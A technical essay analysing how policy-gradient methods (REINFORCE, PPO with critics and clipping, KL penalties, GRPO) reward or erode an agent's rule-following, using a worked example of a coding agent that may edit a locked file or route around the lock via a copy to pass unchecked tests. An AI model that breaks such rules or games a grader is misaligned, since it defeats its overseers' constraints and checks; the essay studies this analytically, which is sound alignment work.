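# How policy-gradient training treats rule-following actions in episodes that fail

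## How REINFORCE credits and blames a rule-following action

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Policy-gradient methods made this later stage popular, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They directly raise the probabilities that a model gives to actions in better-scored attempts and lower the probabilities of actions in worse-scored ones.

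When an agent follows a rule by refusing a request, asking for permission or leaving a protected file alone, REINFORCE treats this like any other action. If the attempt then fails, REINFORCE can make that action less likely, along with everything else the agent did, even if the action had nothing to do with the failure. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how much this weakens rule-following over many attempts. The answer is less exact for real training, but the simple cases help identify what to examine there.

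The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, an action is strictly one token, meaning a word or piece of a word. But a single token often commits the model to a whole course of action, such as refusing, so this decision token can stand for the whole course. An episode is one complete run at a task, from the prompt to the final score. Many tasks have only an outcome reward, a score given at the end of the episode that is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm subtracts a reference score, called the baseline, from this reward to determine whether the episode went better or worse than expected. The difference is called the advantage.

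### The argument that outcomes wear rules away

A more general form of the worry about rule-following appears in the debate on AI alignment. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a post on why he expects future AI to be hard to align, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes consequentialist preferences, which are about how the world turns out, chiefly in the distant future, from other preferences, such as a wish to be honest or to be a good friend. He thinks a very capable AI could have both.

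A reader's comment under the post describes how the second kind might not last. If developers install fixed rules in an AI while also training it to accomplish goals, the commenter argues, training gives the AI a continual incentive to game the rules and get around them. Training reinforces current systems only for the outcomes of their behaviour, and consequentialist desires serve those outcomes better, so training "tends to gradually nudge the AIs towards having consequentialist goals". The commenter rightly put a question mark after the claim that consequentialist desires serve those outcomes better, because the argument depends on it.

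The comment ends by noting that the post addresses the same point, which Byrnes calls the Training Argument. The argument is that training selects for high reward, and in the limit the models with the highest reward are the ones that pursue reward explicitly and care about nothing else. Byrnes replies that this depends on the details of the training. He takes the argument seriously for the brain-like AI that he expects to succeed today's language models, because practical reinforcement learning mostly uses what he calls behaviourist reward functions, which score outward behaviour and its results. He thinks the human brain builds compassion and norm-following with a different kind of reward. He is less sure about language models. He suggests that training on tasks with checkable answers may make models behave worse as it makes them more competent, and he does not know whether anyone can eliminate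 that loss entirely.

An outcome reward is behaviourist in this sense. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that learns from such a reward, so it is a good one for testing the middle step.

### The update rule

Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. The name is an acronym, with some strain, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In the notation that Lambert gives, the change in the parameters θ after an action is

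Δθ = α (r − b) e

Here α is the learning rate, a positive step size. The offset reinforcement r − b, or advantage, is the reward minus the baseline. The eligibility e, written as ∇ log π(a | s) in modern papers, is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of the sampled action a in situation s. The update moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

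The rule follows from the aim of raising the average reward, which is the sum over all possible episodes of each episode's reward times its probability. How this sum changes with the parameters θ depends on the slope of each probability, which equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of the average reward is therefore itself an average, over episodes that the policy produces, of the reward times the slope of the episode's log-probability. A training run can estimate this average by running episodes. The log-probability of an episode is a sum with one term for each action of the policy and one for each response of the environment. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the slope. This leaves one eligibility term per action, each multiplied by the same episode reward.

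REINFORCE can blame a rule-following action for a failure it did not cause. Suppose an agent leaves a protected file alone at the start of a task and misspells a variable forty steps later. The tests fail, and leaving the file alone gets the same negative advantage as the misspelling. One version of the update rule counts only the reward that arrives after each action, but this makes no difference when the only reward is a score at the end of the episode. Lambert notes that methods without a critic, a second network that estimates the chance of success from each point in an episode, generally give every token the same advantage.

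Everything so far concerns the sampled update, which is the change the algorithm computes from the episodes it drew. The expected update is the average of that change over all the episodes the policy could have produced. A rule can receive heavy blame in the sampled update even when it receives none in the expected update.

### A locked file

Suppose a coding agent must make a set of tests pass, but its instructions forbid it to edit a relevant file. When the agent reaches that file, it follows the rule 80% of the time, looks for a solution elsewhere, and succeeds with probability 0.3. The other 20% of the time, it edits the file and succeeds with probability 0.7. The scoring program runs the tests but doesn't check whether the agent edited the file. The agent's average success rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

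Suppose the policy has one score, or logit, for "keep" and one for "edit", and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Let p be the probability of keeping the lock, and let Q(keep) and Q(edit) be the probabilities of reward after each choice. The eligibility on the "keep" logit is then 1 − p when the agent keeps the lock and −p when it edits. With p = 0.8, these are 0.2 and −0.8. For the same reward, editing moves the logit four times as far as keeping does, which offsets the fact that the agent edits a quarter as often.

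For a learning rate of 1, the expected update on the "keep" logit adds the two choices, each with its probability:

p (1 − p) (Q(keep) − b) − (1 − p) p (Q(edit) − b) = p (1 − p) (Q(keep) − Q(edit))

The baseline b appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the result is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.064. The "edit" logit rises by the same amount, so on average, training makes the agent less likely to keep the lock.

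The Q values already account for whatever happens later in the episode, including mistakes such as misspelled variables. A mistake that is equally common after both choices lowers both chances of success equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. The blame assigned to the early decision for the later mistake therefore averages out, leaving only the decision's own effect on the chance of success.

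Episodes fall into four kinds, and what each contributes depends a good deal on the reward and the baseline. The table gives the sampled update on the "keep" logit for each kind.

| Episode | Chance | Reward 1 or 0, baseline 0 | Reward 1 or 0, baseline 0.38 | Reward 0 or −1, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the lock, succeeds | 0.24 | +0.200 | +0.124 | 0 |
| Keeps the lock, fails | 0.56 | 0 | −0.076 | −0.200 |
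| Edits, succeeds | 0.14 | −0.800 | −0.496 | 0 |
| Edits, fails | 0.06 | 0 | +0.304 | +0.800 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | −0.064 | −0.064 | −0.064 |

With a baseline of 0, a failed episode changes nothing, so no lock-keeping action is ever penalized. Training still weakens the rule, because successful edits push it down by 0.112 on average, while successful lock-keeping episodes push it up by only 0.048. With a baseline of 0.38, the average success rate, the agent in the most common kind of episode by far keeps the lock, fails, and becomes slightly less likely to keep it next time. The expected update is the same with both baselines, although an engineer reading the logs of the two runs would probably describe them quite differently.

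### Why the baseline cannot matter on average

The cancellation is general. For any situation s and any baseline b that does not depend on which action the agent took, the baseline's average contribution to the update is

Σ π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · Σ ∇π(a | s) = b · ∇(1) = 0

where the sums run over all actions. The first step again uses the fact that a probability times the slope of its logarithm is the slope of the probability. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their total has no slope. The argument works for any number of actions and for any network, and Lambert states it for baselines that vary from one situation to the next.

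Baselines reduce the noise in policy-gradient updates. In the locked-file case, the update from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 0.31 with a baseline of 0 and about 0.21 with a baseline of 0.38. Both are large compared with the average update of −0.064, so the less noisy version is preferable for training.

The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action. A plain batch average depends on it slightly, because the average includes the episode's own reward. Lambert describes a leave-one-out version that averages only the other attempts at the same prompt and is exactly unbiased. With K attempts, the plain average multiplies the expected update by (K − 1)/K without changing its direction. GRPO, a later algorithm that scores attempts at one prompt against each other, builds on a baseline of this kind.

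Making the reward for failure negative is not in itself harsher on the rule. With rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure, the average update is still −0.064, as the last column of the table shows. These rewards are each 1 lower than before, which is equivalent to using a baseline of 1, so successes produce no update and the whole average comes from failures. If a developer instead keeps the reward for success at 1 and sets failure at −1, the gap between the rewards doubles, and the expected update doubles to −0.128. Doubling the learning rate would have the same effect, and it gives neither choice a new advantage over the other.

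### A rule that costs nothing

If the locked file is instead irrelevant to the task, and the agent succeeds with chance 0.5 whether or not it edits the file, the rule is no longer binding, meaning that keeping it no longer lowers the chance of reward. With a baseline of 0.5, each episode in which the agent keeps the lock and fails moves the "keep" logit by −0.1, and each one in which it keeps the lock and succeeds moves the logit by +0.1. Each kind makes up 40% of episodes, so their effects cancel. Episodes in which the agent edits the file also cancel, because successes move the logit by −0.4 and failures by +0.4, and each makes up 10% of episodes. The expected update is therefore zero, even though half of all lock-keeping episodes end in blame.

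That case may be too easy, because its successes offset its failures. Suppose instead that the task is hard and the agent succeeds with probability 0.1 after either choice, while the baseline stays at 0.5, as could happen when a trainer averages over a batch of mostly easier tasks. Both choices now have an average advantage of −0.4. Episodes in which the agent keeps the lock succeed so rarely that together they push the "keep" logit down by 0.064, which equals the whole expected update when the rule was binding. But the agent also fails in most of the episodes in which it edits the file, and each of those failures makes editing less likely and keeping more likely. Together, the editing episodes push the "keep" logit up by 0.064, so the expected update is again zero.

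In the hard case, a training log would show an agent that kept its rule, failed nine times in ten, and got a negative advantage nearly every time. None of this is evidence that training is eroding the rule. Whether it is depends on how much reward the agent gets when it breaks the rule in the same situation, which a log of rule-following failures doesn't show. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average there, the rule is binding and training erodes it in expectation, even under a baseline that never gives a failure a negative advantage.

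This partly answers the comment on Byrnes's post. Outcomes are "served better" by breaking a rule only in situations where Q(keep) − Q(edit) is negative. Where the difference is zero, outcome rewards don't push the agent either way on average. If the agent tends to break things when it edits the locked file, the difference is positive and the same training strengthens the rule. The drift the commenter describes requires situations in which following the rule lowers the expected reward. Training will very likely include some if developers set hard tasks and score them with programs that check only the result.

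The other half of the comment, that training rewards routing around a rule, also matches the arithmetic. With any number of actions, the expected update to an action's logit is its probability times the difference between its chance of success and the policy's average. In an example with three actions, the agent respects the lock 75% of the time, edits the locked file 20% of the time, and 5% of the time copies the file, edits the copy and points the program at it, which leaves the lock technically intact. Respecting the lock succeeds with chance 0.3 and each of the other two actions with chance 0.7, so the average is 0.40. The expected update is -0.075 for respecting the lock, +0.060 for editing the file and +0.015 for using the copy. The copy's update is smaller than the edit's only because the agent tries it less often. If a developer then stopped the direct edits but left the scoring unchanged,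 training would still tend to make using the copy more likely and respecting the lock less likely.

Still, these statements are all about the probabilities of actions, while the comment is about desires and goals. We can't tell from the update rule whether an agent that edits locked files more often has acquired a goal for which it edits them.

### How fast a binding rule goes

The expected update is proportional to p (1 − p), so learning is slow when p is close to 1. Suppose the learning rate is 1, each step averages over enough episodes to match the expected update, and the two chances of success stay at 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of keeping the lock then falls from 0.80 to 0.78 in the first step and drops below one half on the ninth. An agent that started at 0.99 would need about 130 steps to fall to 0.80, because at 0.99 it edits the file only once in a hundred episodes, and training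 can reinforce only the actions the agent takes. If an agent never edited the file, training would not push it away from keeping the lock, however many of its attempts failed.

So a rule that a model almost always follows erodes slowly at first, then faster as the model follows it less often. A test early in training could easily miss this erosion.

The weakest assumption here is that the chances of success stay fixed, because the agent is also learning to program. If it gets good enough to succeed 70% of the time with the file locked, following the rule no longer lowers its chance of success. The pressure on p then ends, but nothing pushes p back towards 0.8. Alternatively, the agent may get better at exploiting the edit, which would widen the gap between the two chances.

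### Where the cancellation gives out

The zeros above are averages over all the episodes a policy could produce, but a training run samples only some of them. When both choices succeed half the time, the update from one episode has a standard deviation of 0.2. A batch of 16 episodes that reach the locked file therefore moves the "keep" logit up or down by about 0.05, nearly as much as the −0.064 of the binding rule. With 1,600 episodes, the figure is 0.005. This noise averages out over many runs, but in a single run it can lead the agent to keep the lock less often, and nothing in the reward will then restore the habit. The noise also hides real erosion, because even with a binding rule, an occasional batch of 16 will strengthen the rule.

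Shared parameters are a bigger complication. The locked-file agent had two logits for a single situation, while a neural network uses the same parameters to compute its probabilities in every situation. The proof about baselines still holds, so situations where following the rule doesn't reduce expected reward contribute zero, on average, to the update of every parameter, but other situations also contribute. Suppose following the rule reduces expected reward in half the tasks and makes no difference in the other half, and the network uses a single logit for all locked files. The expected update to that logit is −0.032, which makes the agent more likely to edit locked files even in tasks where it gains nothing by doing so.

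Sharing a logit across situations can also protect a rule. Suppose keeping the lock raises the chance of success by 0.1 in 95% of situations and lowers it by 0.4 in the other 5%. The update to a single shared logit is then +0.012, and the agent keeps the lock even where an edit would make success more likely. If the network distinguishes the two kinds of situation, training strengthens the rule in the 95% and erodes it in the 5%. Byrnes uses the same percentages to describe what he considers a common misconception, that an agent with good reason to follow norms in 95% of situations will also follow them in the 5% where it has none. He thinks people believe this because humans have innate social drives and most of them care about fitting in. He grants that a language model's nice behaviour mostly persists when the situation changes, because the model learned it from human text, but he expects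 this to matter less as reinforcement learning plays a larger role. The arithmetic allows either outcome. Which one occurs depends on how finely the network distinguishes situations, which would have to be measured.

Rare actions cause a further complication, which *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) analyses in a simple setting. An agent chooses among three or more actions, only one of which earns a reward, and the policy already favours that action. The expected update points in the direction of improvement, but the sampled update often does not, because each time the agent draws a rare wrong action, the negative advantage causes a large parameter change that is mostly perpendicular to that direction. This change brings little benefit, since the policy was already avoiding the wrong action. The effect requires at least three actions, because with two the policy can only move along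 a single line, and it fades as the batch grows.

A failure can reduce a rare action's probability by a larger proportion than a common action's. Showing this with the locked-file agent requires a third choice, so the agent now asks the user for permission in 1% of episodes, keeps the lock without asking in 79% and edits the file in 20%. The baseline stays at 0.38, and each update uses a single episode with a learning rate of 1. If the agent kept the lock and failed, the chance of keeping it falls from 79% to 76%. If it asked and failed, the chance of asking falls from 1% to about 0.5%, whereas a success would have raised it to 2.7%. Real batches are larger and their steps smaller, but the proportions are similar, and whether a rare request for permission becomes more or less common depends on how its first few trials happen to turn out. Osband calls a rare action with a negative advantage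 a blunder. That seems right for the digit-guessing and control tasks in his experiments, but a rare request for permission can be a sound choice that fails through bad luck.

His remedy multiplies each term of the update by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the advantage times the action's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. It approaches 1 for rare actions that succeed and 0 for rare actions that fail, and stays near one half for common actions. In the symmetric case with 100 actions and a policy that picks the wrong action half the time, the gated update's misalignment with the true direction is only 4% of the ordinary method's.

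Osband also finds a second fault, which remains even with unlimited data. When one step has to serve many situations, the ordinary expected update gives most of its weight to those where the policy already does well. In his test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the learner guessed a digit and found out only whether the guess was right. Drawing 100 guesses per image instead of one removed most of the first fault but left the second. The gated method closed roughly half the gap to supervised learning, in which the learner sees the correct labels. The second fault suggests, though Osband does not discuss this, that an agent that only occasionally solves a hard task within the rules will learn little about how to do so more often.

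The gate would remove most of the blame that a rare request for permission receives when an attempt fails. It would also favour a rare violation that succeeds. The proof about baselines no longer applies, because the gate changes the expected update as well as the noise. When keeping and editing both succeed half the time and the baseline is 0.5, the ordinary expected update on the "keep" logit is zero. With Osband's gate at its standard setting, it is −0.013. Editing is the rarer choice, so its successes count for more than its failures, and the agent drifts towards it even though editing succeeds no more often than keeping. Osband's result that the gate leaves an optimal policy unchanged relies on advantages that vanish at the optimum, but here the advantage is always 0.5 or −0.5.

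## The same agent under PPO, with a learned estimate of success

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps the basic update rule of REINFORCE but calculates the advantage differently and discourages any single batch of episodes from moving the policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later adopted it for language models.

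The advantage comes from the critic, usually a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces one number instead of next-token probabilities. At each token, the critic reads everything so far and predicts the average reward from there on. This prediction is the value, V. When the outcome reward is 1 or 0, V is an estimate of the chance of success. A critic can require a lot of memory. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a critic as large as the agent, so the training hardware must hold two networks of 122 billion parameters each.

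### One failed episode, step by step

The critic lets the algorithm score each step by how much the chance of success changed. The one-step error is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward for that step, which is zero until the end of the episode. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed in detail, adds up the errors from the current step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

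A = δ(now) + λ δ(1 step later) + λ² δ(2 steps later) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The full formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves this out. At λ = 0, the advantage is the step's own error. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(now), which is REINFORCE with the critic's prediction as the baseline.

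Suppose the coding agent reaches the locked file, keeps the lock, takes a neutral step and then makes a mistake that fails the tests. An accurate critic estimates the chance of success at 0.38 before the decision and 0.30 after it.

| Step | V before | V after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the lock | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.38 |
| Neutral step | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
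| Mistake, tests fail | 0.30 | episode over, reward 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

If the rule is non-binding and the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after the decision, the whole drop in that chance happens at the later mistake. Keeping the lock then gets an advantage of 0 at λ = 0, −0.45 at λ = 0.95 and −0.50 at λ = 1.

So an accurate critic with a low λ removes the blame for later mistakes. It doesn't protect a binding rule, because the −0.08 that remains is what keeping the lock really costs compared with the agent's average behaviour. Editing the file raises the chance of success from 0.38 to 0.70, an advantage of +0.32. Averaged over both choices, the update on the "keep" logit is

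0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.08) − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.32 = −0.064

This is the same expected update as under REINFORCE. It is also the same for every λ, because an accurate critic's later errors average to zero.

Lowering λ does reduce the noise. The standard deviation of the update from a single episode falls from about 0.21 at λ = 1 to about 0.10 at λ = 0. For the non-binding rule it falls to zero, so the agent no longer loses the habit through bad luck. For the binding rule, less noise makes the erosion steadier. At λ = 0, keeping the lock gets −0.08 even when the agent goes on to pass the tests, so every episode that reaches the file weakens the rule, whereas under REINFORCE an occasional lucky batch strengthened it.

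### The values of λ in use

A language model takes one step per token, so even with λ close to 1, the outcome can have almost no effect on the credit an early decision receives. With λ = 0.95, as in the 2017 PPO experiments, a failure at the last token of a 1,000-token episode would have practically no effect on the credit given to the first.

Recent work on language models mostly avoids such settings. *T1* and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) use λ = 1. Others set λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the episode's length, so that the last error has about the same weight at the first token regardless of length. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, chose α = 0.4 after training a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. The model fitted the training problems fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on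 a separate competition soon declined. Using λ = 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tried α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5.

The table shows how much of the last error reaches the first token.

| λ | Used by | 100-token episode | 1,000-token episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Schulman and colleagues, for robots and games | 0.006 | practically 0 |
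| 0.99 | Qi and colleagues, as a comparison | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 − 1/(0.4L) | Qi and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 − 1/(0.5L) | Wei and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | *T1*; Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an agent leaves an irrelevant locked file alone at the start of a 1,000-token episode and fails on the last token. If the critic is accurate, the blame on that first decision is −0.50 at λ = 1 but only about −0.04 with Qi and colleagues' setting. Developers have a good reason to choose λ = 1, because critics are often wrong, but the blame in individual episodes is then nearly the same as under REINFORCE.

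### What a wrong critic does

With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the expected update. With a lower λ, its predictions replace part of the observed outcome. The 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation points out that this biases the update whenever the critic is inaccurate, and that more data doesn't remove the bias.

A biased critic can weaken rule-following even when the rule doesn't lower the agent's chance of success. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it edits the file, but the critic learned mostly from tasks where the lock was an obstacle. The critic's estimate of success is 0.5 before the decision, 0.4 after the agent keeps the lock and 0.6 after it edits the file. The expected update on the "keep" logit is −0.032 at λ = 0, half the update for the binding rule, and zero at λ = 1.

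*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate critics are when language models are trained on mathematics problems. It estimated the true chance of success at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations from that step. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the critic's predictions started out poor and improved until about 65% were within 0.05 of this estimate. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at giving the highest value to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. This is worrying for rule-following, because crediting a decision to leave a locked file alone or edit it requires this kind of comparison.

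Explained variance, a common check on critics, would not have revealed the problem. It measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic accounts for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 in these runs, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones while missing what changes within an attempt. Qi and colleagues also found that when they trained the critic on targets built partly from its own earlier predictions, explained variance against those targets rose close to 1 while the training of the policy remained unstable.

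Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with resampling. It returns to each step of an attempt, samples nine new continuations by default and uses their success rate as the value. The estimated advantage of a step is the change in this rate, as at λ = 0. This estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, but it is still noisy. For the agent that keeps the lock, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 around the true −0.08. Even so, VinePPO matched ordinary PPO's best accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model with 2.8 times fewer updates and about a third less time. The trainer can restart a mathematics solution anywhere because it is only text, but for a coding agent it would also have to restore the files and running programs.

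Li and colleagues repeated the check in 2026 on a newer model with 4 billion parameters, using 128 to 256 continuations at each point. The true chance of success often jumped between neighbouring points in a solution while the critic's prediction barely moved, and sometimes the prediction moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening. One cause they identify is that the critic learns from the same target, the final reward R, at every token of a response. For a single response, the average squared error splits into two parts:

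average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

The second part penalizes any change in the prediction along the way. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimize the total error, because the same point can lead to both successes and failures. But a real critic is trained on few continuations of any one point. The other cause is that neighbouring tokens share nearly all their text, so they push the critic in nearly the same direction. Training the critic at only three or four well-spaced points per response reduced the flattening and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 37.6% to 45.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only two points.

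The effect of flattening on a rule depends on λ. Suppose the critic predicts 0.38 from the decision until the end of the episode, whatever the agent does. The expected update for the binding rule is then −0.064 × λⁿ, where n is the number of steps between the decision and the end. With n = 100 and λ = 0.95, this is about −0.0004, so the rule hardly erodes. This protection is accidental, and the same critic would also fail to reinforce a rule that helps the agent succeed. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in their runs, so flattening made the updates noisier without biasing them.

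The accuracy of credit may also depend on when the agent makes the decision. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic's error grew over the course of a solution, and suggested that this was because early steps more closely resemble the training data. *TPPO* (2026), which trains the critic to model how values change, reports smaller errors than ordinary PPO throughout a response, though they also grow towards the end. A refusal in the first few tokens could therefore get more accurate credit than a request for permission late in a long task, although both experiments measured reasoning rather than rule-following.

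Wei and colleagues compared PPO with the critic-free method GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on simple control tasks. PPO generally did better with small batches, where the critic's noise reduction is most useful. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook the versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic and matched those that relied on it lightly. This is expected if larger batches remove noise but not the critic's bias. In the terminal-agent runs, which most resemble the coding example, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch size, 2,048 episodes, and each setting was run only once.

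Some researchers are trying to build better critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes one that reasons in text before it gives an estimate. Qi and colleagues give the critic the reference answer, which they withhold from the policy. More accurate critics would make lower values of λ safer and would estimate more precisely how much a binding rule lowers the chance of success.

### How clipping limits each batch

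PPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch of episodes. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch. For each sampled token, the probability ratio ρ is its current probability divided by its probability when the agent sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with ε = 0.2, and *T1* and Li and colleagues still use it.

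When the advantage A is negative and ρ falls below 1 − ε, the minimum equals the constant (1 − ε)A, so the token's gradient is zero. When ρ is above 1 + ε, the minimum is ρA, and the gradient keeps lowering the token's probability. This happens when other episodes in the batch have made an action more likely although it failed in this one. If a request for permission had probability 0.01 when the agent sampled it and now has 0.05, ρ is 5, and the gradient multiplies the failed episode's negative advantage by five. Dual clipping, a variant of PPO, limits this by also stopping the gradient of a negative-advantage token once its ratio exceeds a second, higher limit, such as 3.

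With ε = 0.2, a blamed action with a probability of 0.80 can fall to 0.64 before its gradient stops, while a rewarded action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Qi and colleagues criticize this difference and use a variant that limits the absolute change in probability. With a limit of 0.1, the common action would stop at 0.70 and the rare one at 0.11. This would help an agent learn a useful but rare request for permission, but it would equally speed up the learning of a rare violation that earns reward.

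In the locked-file example, clipping also makes the result depend on λ. Suppose the trainer takes many small steps on one large batch, and the probability of keeping the lock drops from 0.80 to 0.76. The probability of editing rises from 0.20 to 0.24, where clipping removes the gradient from successful edits. At λ = 1, failed edits and successful attempts that kept the lock still push towards keeping it. Together they outweigh the failed attempts that kept it, so the probability settles near 0.76. At λ = 0 with an accurate critic, every lock-keeping action has an advantage of −0.08, so the probability keeps falling until clipping removes that gradient too, at 0.64. The proof that baselines don't matter on average therefore covers only the first step on a batch. After that, clipping depends on the sign of each advantage, which the baseline can change.

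These figures are not hard limits, because clipping only "removes the incentive" to move the ratio out of the interval, as Schulman and colleagues put it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a real constraint. The ratio starts at 1 for every batch, so the first step is never clipped and can overshoot if it is large. Gradients from other tokens also change the shared parameters and can push an action's probability past the point where its own gradient stopped. The changes also compound, since each batch starts from the new policy. If the probability of the rule-following action falls by the full 20% each time, it goes from 0.80 to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so it can fall below half in three batches.

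### Holding a rule in place with a reference model

Unlike clipping, a penalty for drifting away from a fixed model can pull the agent back toward where it started. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the objective. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard version of PPO for language models, as Lambert describes it, the trainer subtracts the penalty from each token's reward before calculating advantages. The 2017 PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but it measured the distance from the previous policy. That penalty slows each update but doesn't pull the agent back to where it started.

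For the locked-file agent, the expected update on the "keep" logit becomes

p (1 − p) [Q(keep) − Q(edit) − β (log-odds of p − log-odds of p_ref)]

where p_ref is the reference model's probability of keeping the lock and the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). At the start, p equals p_ref and the penalty has no effect, so the rule begins to erode at the usual rate. The resistance grows as the agent drifts, until it balances the reward for editing. With the chances of success fixed at 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of keeping the lock settles at these values:

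| β | Reference model keeps the lock 80% of the time | Reference model keeps it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The penalty is too weak when β is small compared with the gain from breaking the rule. To keep the lock more often than not, the agent that starts at 80% needs a β of at least 0.29, and the one that starts at 99% needs about 0.09. A stronger initial habit helps, but it can't make up for a very small β. A large β also holds back the improvements in programming that the developer wants, because the penalty applies to every token.

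If the rule is non-binding, any positive β is enough in expectation, because breaking the rule earns no extra reward for the penalty to offset. If an unlucky batch moves the agent away from the reference model, the penalty pulls it back, which outcome rewards alone would not do.

Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and that many projects now go without this protection entirely. Li and colleagues set their penalty to zero. Even a strong penalty only preserves what the reference model already does, so if that model edits locked files in most episodes, the penalty will tend to preserve that behaviour.

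## The same agent under GRPO, compared with a group of attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models to do mathematics, introduced the method to save the computing resources that a critic requires. The trainer samples a group of G attempts at one prompt, scores them all and gives each attempt the advantage

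A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where r is the attempt's reward. PPO's clipping still applies, and the original version also has a KL penalty.

As under REINFORCE, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this for outcome rewards without discounting. The baseline is a single number for the whole group, so the advantage doesn't depend on a token's position. Their theorem covers the version that only subtracts the mean, but the result also holds after dividing by the standard deviation, since that is also one number per group.

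GRPO can therefore separate the effect of keeping the lock from the effect of a later mistake only by comparing attempts that kept the lock with attempts that didn't.

Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased in tasks with several turns, because it keeps subtracting the average for the original prompt after the agent's prospects have changed. This makes individual advantages less accurate, but the error doesn't depend on what the agent does next. By the proof about baselines, the error therefore adds noise to the update at that step without changing the update's average.

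### How the other attempts set the blame

With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed attempt's advantage depends only on how many others in its group succeeded. If k of 8 attempts succeed, each failed attempt gets an advantage of −√(k/(8 − k)) when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and −k/8 when it doesn't. The last column uses the leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other seven attempts.

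| Successes among 8 attempts | Failed attempt, with division | Failed attempt, without division | Failed attempt, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.125 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| 7 | −2.65 | −0.875 | −1.00 |

When GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, an attempt that follows a rule and fails gets a negative advantage seven times as large when the other seven attempts succeed as when only one does. If all eight attempts fail, the advantage is zero, so refusing a task the agent can't do at all isn't penalized. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which removes one of the problems with REINFORCE, where a baseline averaged over easier tasks gave nearly every attempt at a hard task a negative advantage.

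Groups in which every attempt gets the same result produce no update, and they are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset, each with the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts. If the chance of success is q, all G attempts in a group get the same result with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of 8, this probability averaged 44% over the dataset, and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Even with groups of 64, 17% would produce no update. These figures include groups in which every attempt succeeded. In those groups, an attempt that broke a rule gets no credit for its success, because the attempts that kept the rule also succeeded.

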